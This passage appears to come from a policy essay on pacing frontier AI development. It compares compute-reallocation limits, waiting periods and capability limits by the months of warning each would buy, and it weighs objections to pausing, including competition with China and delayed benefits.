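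Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting compute instead. Companies would log how they use all their chips, publish the share of compute used to improve capabilities, and then reduce that share. In one example, it falls from 66% to 20%, and 51% of compute goes to serving customers. Dean and Larsen argue that basic logs would be too easy to falsify, but that stronger audits could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat.

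In the growth equation for fully automated research, reducing the computing power for research by a factor of 3.3 slows software progress by a factor of 3.3 if λ = 1 and by a factor of 1.8 if λ = 0.5. The table applies these slowdowns and the earlier estimates to a 14-month gap between the SAR and TED-AI, then subtracts the 22 months the government needs.

| Rule in force | Gap in months | Usable warning in months |
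|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | −8 |
| 14-day waiting period | about 14.5 | about −7.5 |
| 60 to 90-day waiting period | 15.5 to 17 | −6.5 to −5 |
| Limit on loss that leaves 52% of the pace | 27 | 5 |
| Research computing cut from 66% to 20%, λ = 0.5 | 25 | 3 |
| The same, λ = 1 | 46 | 24 |

The estimates for the waiting periods come from a simulation and the others from simple scaling, so small differences between rows mean little. The row for loss is optimistic because it assumes companies do not shift their efforts. Still, the waiting periods now being offered would not give this government enough time, while a large cut in research computing might.

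Stored-up progress especially weakens limits on capability level. If companies may not train a better model but keep discovering better algorithms, they can use all the discoveries at once when the limit ends. Algorithms that tripled in efficiency each year would store up 1.6 doublings during a one-year limit. At tenfold a year they would store up 3.3, enough for a single model to pass a milestone three doublings away. Someone could also leak or steal the algorithms during the limit. Larsen and colleagues reply that this makes the limit harmful only if the later rush does more harm than the delay did good, and that companies could lift the limit gradually. They would prefer to restrict research on algorithms as well. Cutting the computing power available for research does that directly, but a company could switch the idle or redirected chips back to research.

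### False alarms and late ones

An early trigger will sometimes stop safe work, and a late one may be useless. If acting too late would do 20 times as much harm as acting without need, a government should act once it thinks the danger is more than about 5% likely (1 in 21). If the two mistakes were equally harmful, it should wait for 50%. Measures that are easy to reverse and do little harm when they aren't needed should therefore have more sensitive triggers. Under a single rule, a government could send in outside evaluators at the first signal, impose a waiting period at the second, and stop training only at the third.

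The wording of a rule matters when measurements are uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Anthropic's speed-up ran from 1.5 to 2.8. This result would have triggered a rule that requires any part of the interval to be above two, but not one that requires the best estimate to reach two or the whole interval to be above two. People who draft a rule should choose between these versions before they see any data, because afterwards each side will prefer the one that suits it.

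Defining capabilities research involves the same choice. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up AI. That makes sense if companies are looking for loopholes. But counting too much safety research would slow the work the extra time is meant for, which is one reason they don't count everything. Repeated false alarms would also make companies and voters less willing to act on the next alarm.

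### Objections to pausing

Amodei supports slowing down but considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, mainly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues answer in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to learn from and less worth stealing. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that America has other ways to hold China back and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions.

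These replies justify a short slowdown better than a long one. Lifland thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small, far longer than the American lead, so it would require an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show that America is serious, then try to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would resume research as slowly as America could without losing.

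Another objection is that a pause delays medical and economic benefits, which Amodei expects to be enormous. How much is delayed depends on what the pause stops. Under Dean and Larsen's plan, companies would keep selling their existing models, and people would have more time to find uses for them. People would still go without anything that only a better model could do, which could be a great loss for someone with an incurable disease.

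Some critics doubt that any company would hold back while its rivals continued. According to The Rupture Brief, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote on 30 November that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost". If this is true, a leading company can stop for a while without a law requiring it. But no outsider is known to have verified the pause, and one company's brief stop is weak evidence that several would honour a limit for a year.

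The hardest question may be when to resume development after a pause. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, argues that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, or is likely to find out soon. A pause that ends only when such evidence exists could last indefinitely, and companies would press for a weaker standard. Larsen and colleagues consider this uncertainty a poor reason to delay the first limit, since they think monitoring, security and society's preparations are all clearly inadequate now. Pachocki's requirement of a concrete milestone in monitoring is a partial answer, but until someone specifies the milestone, a company could claim to have reached it as soon as the limit took effect.
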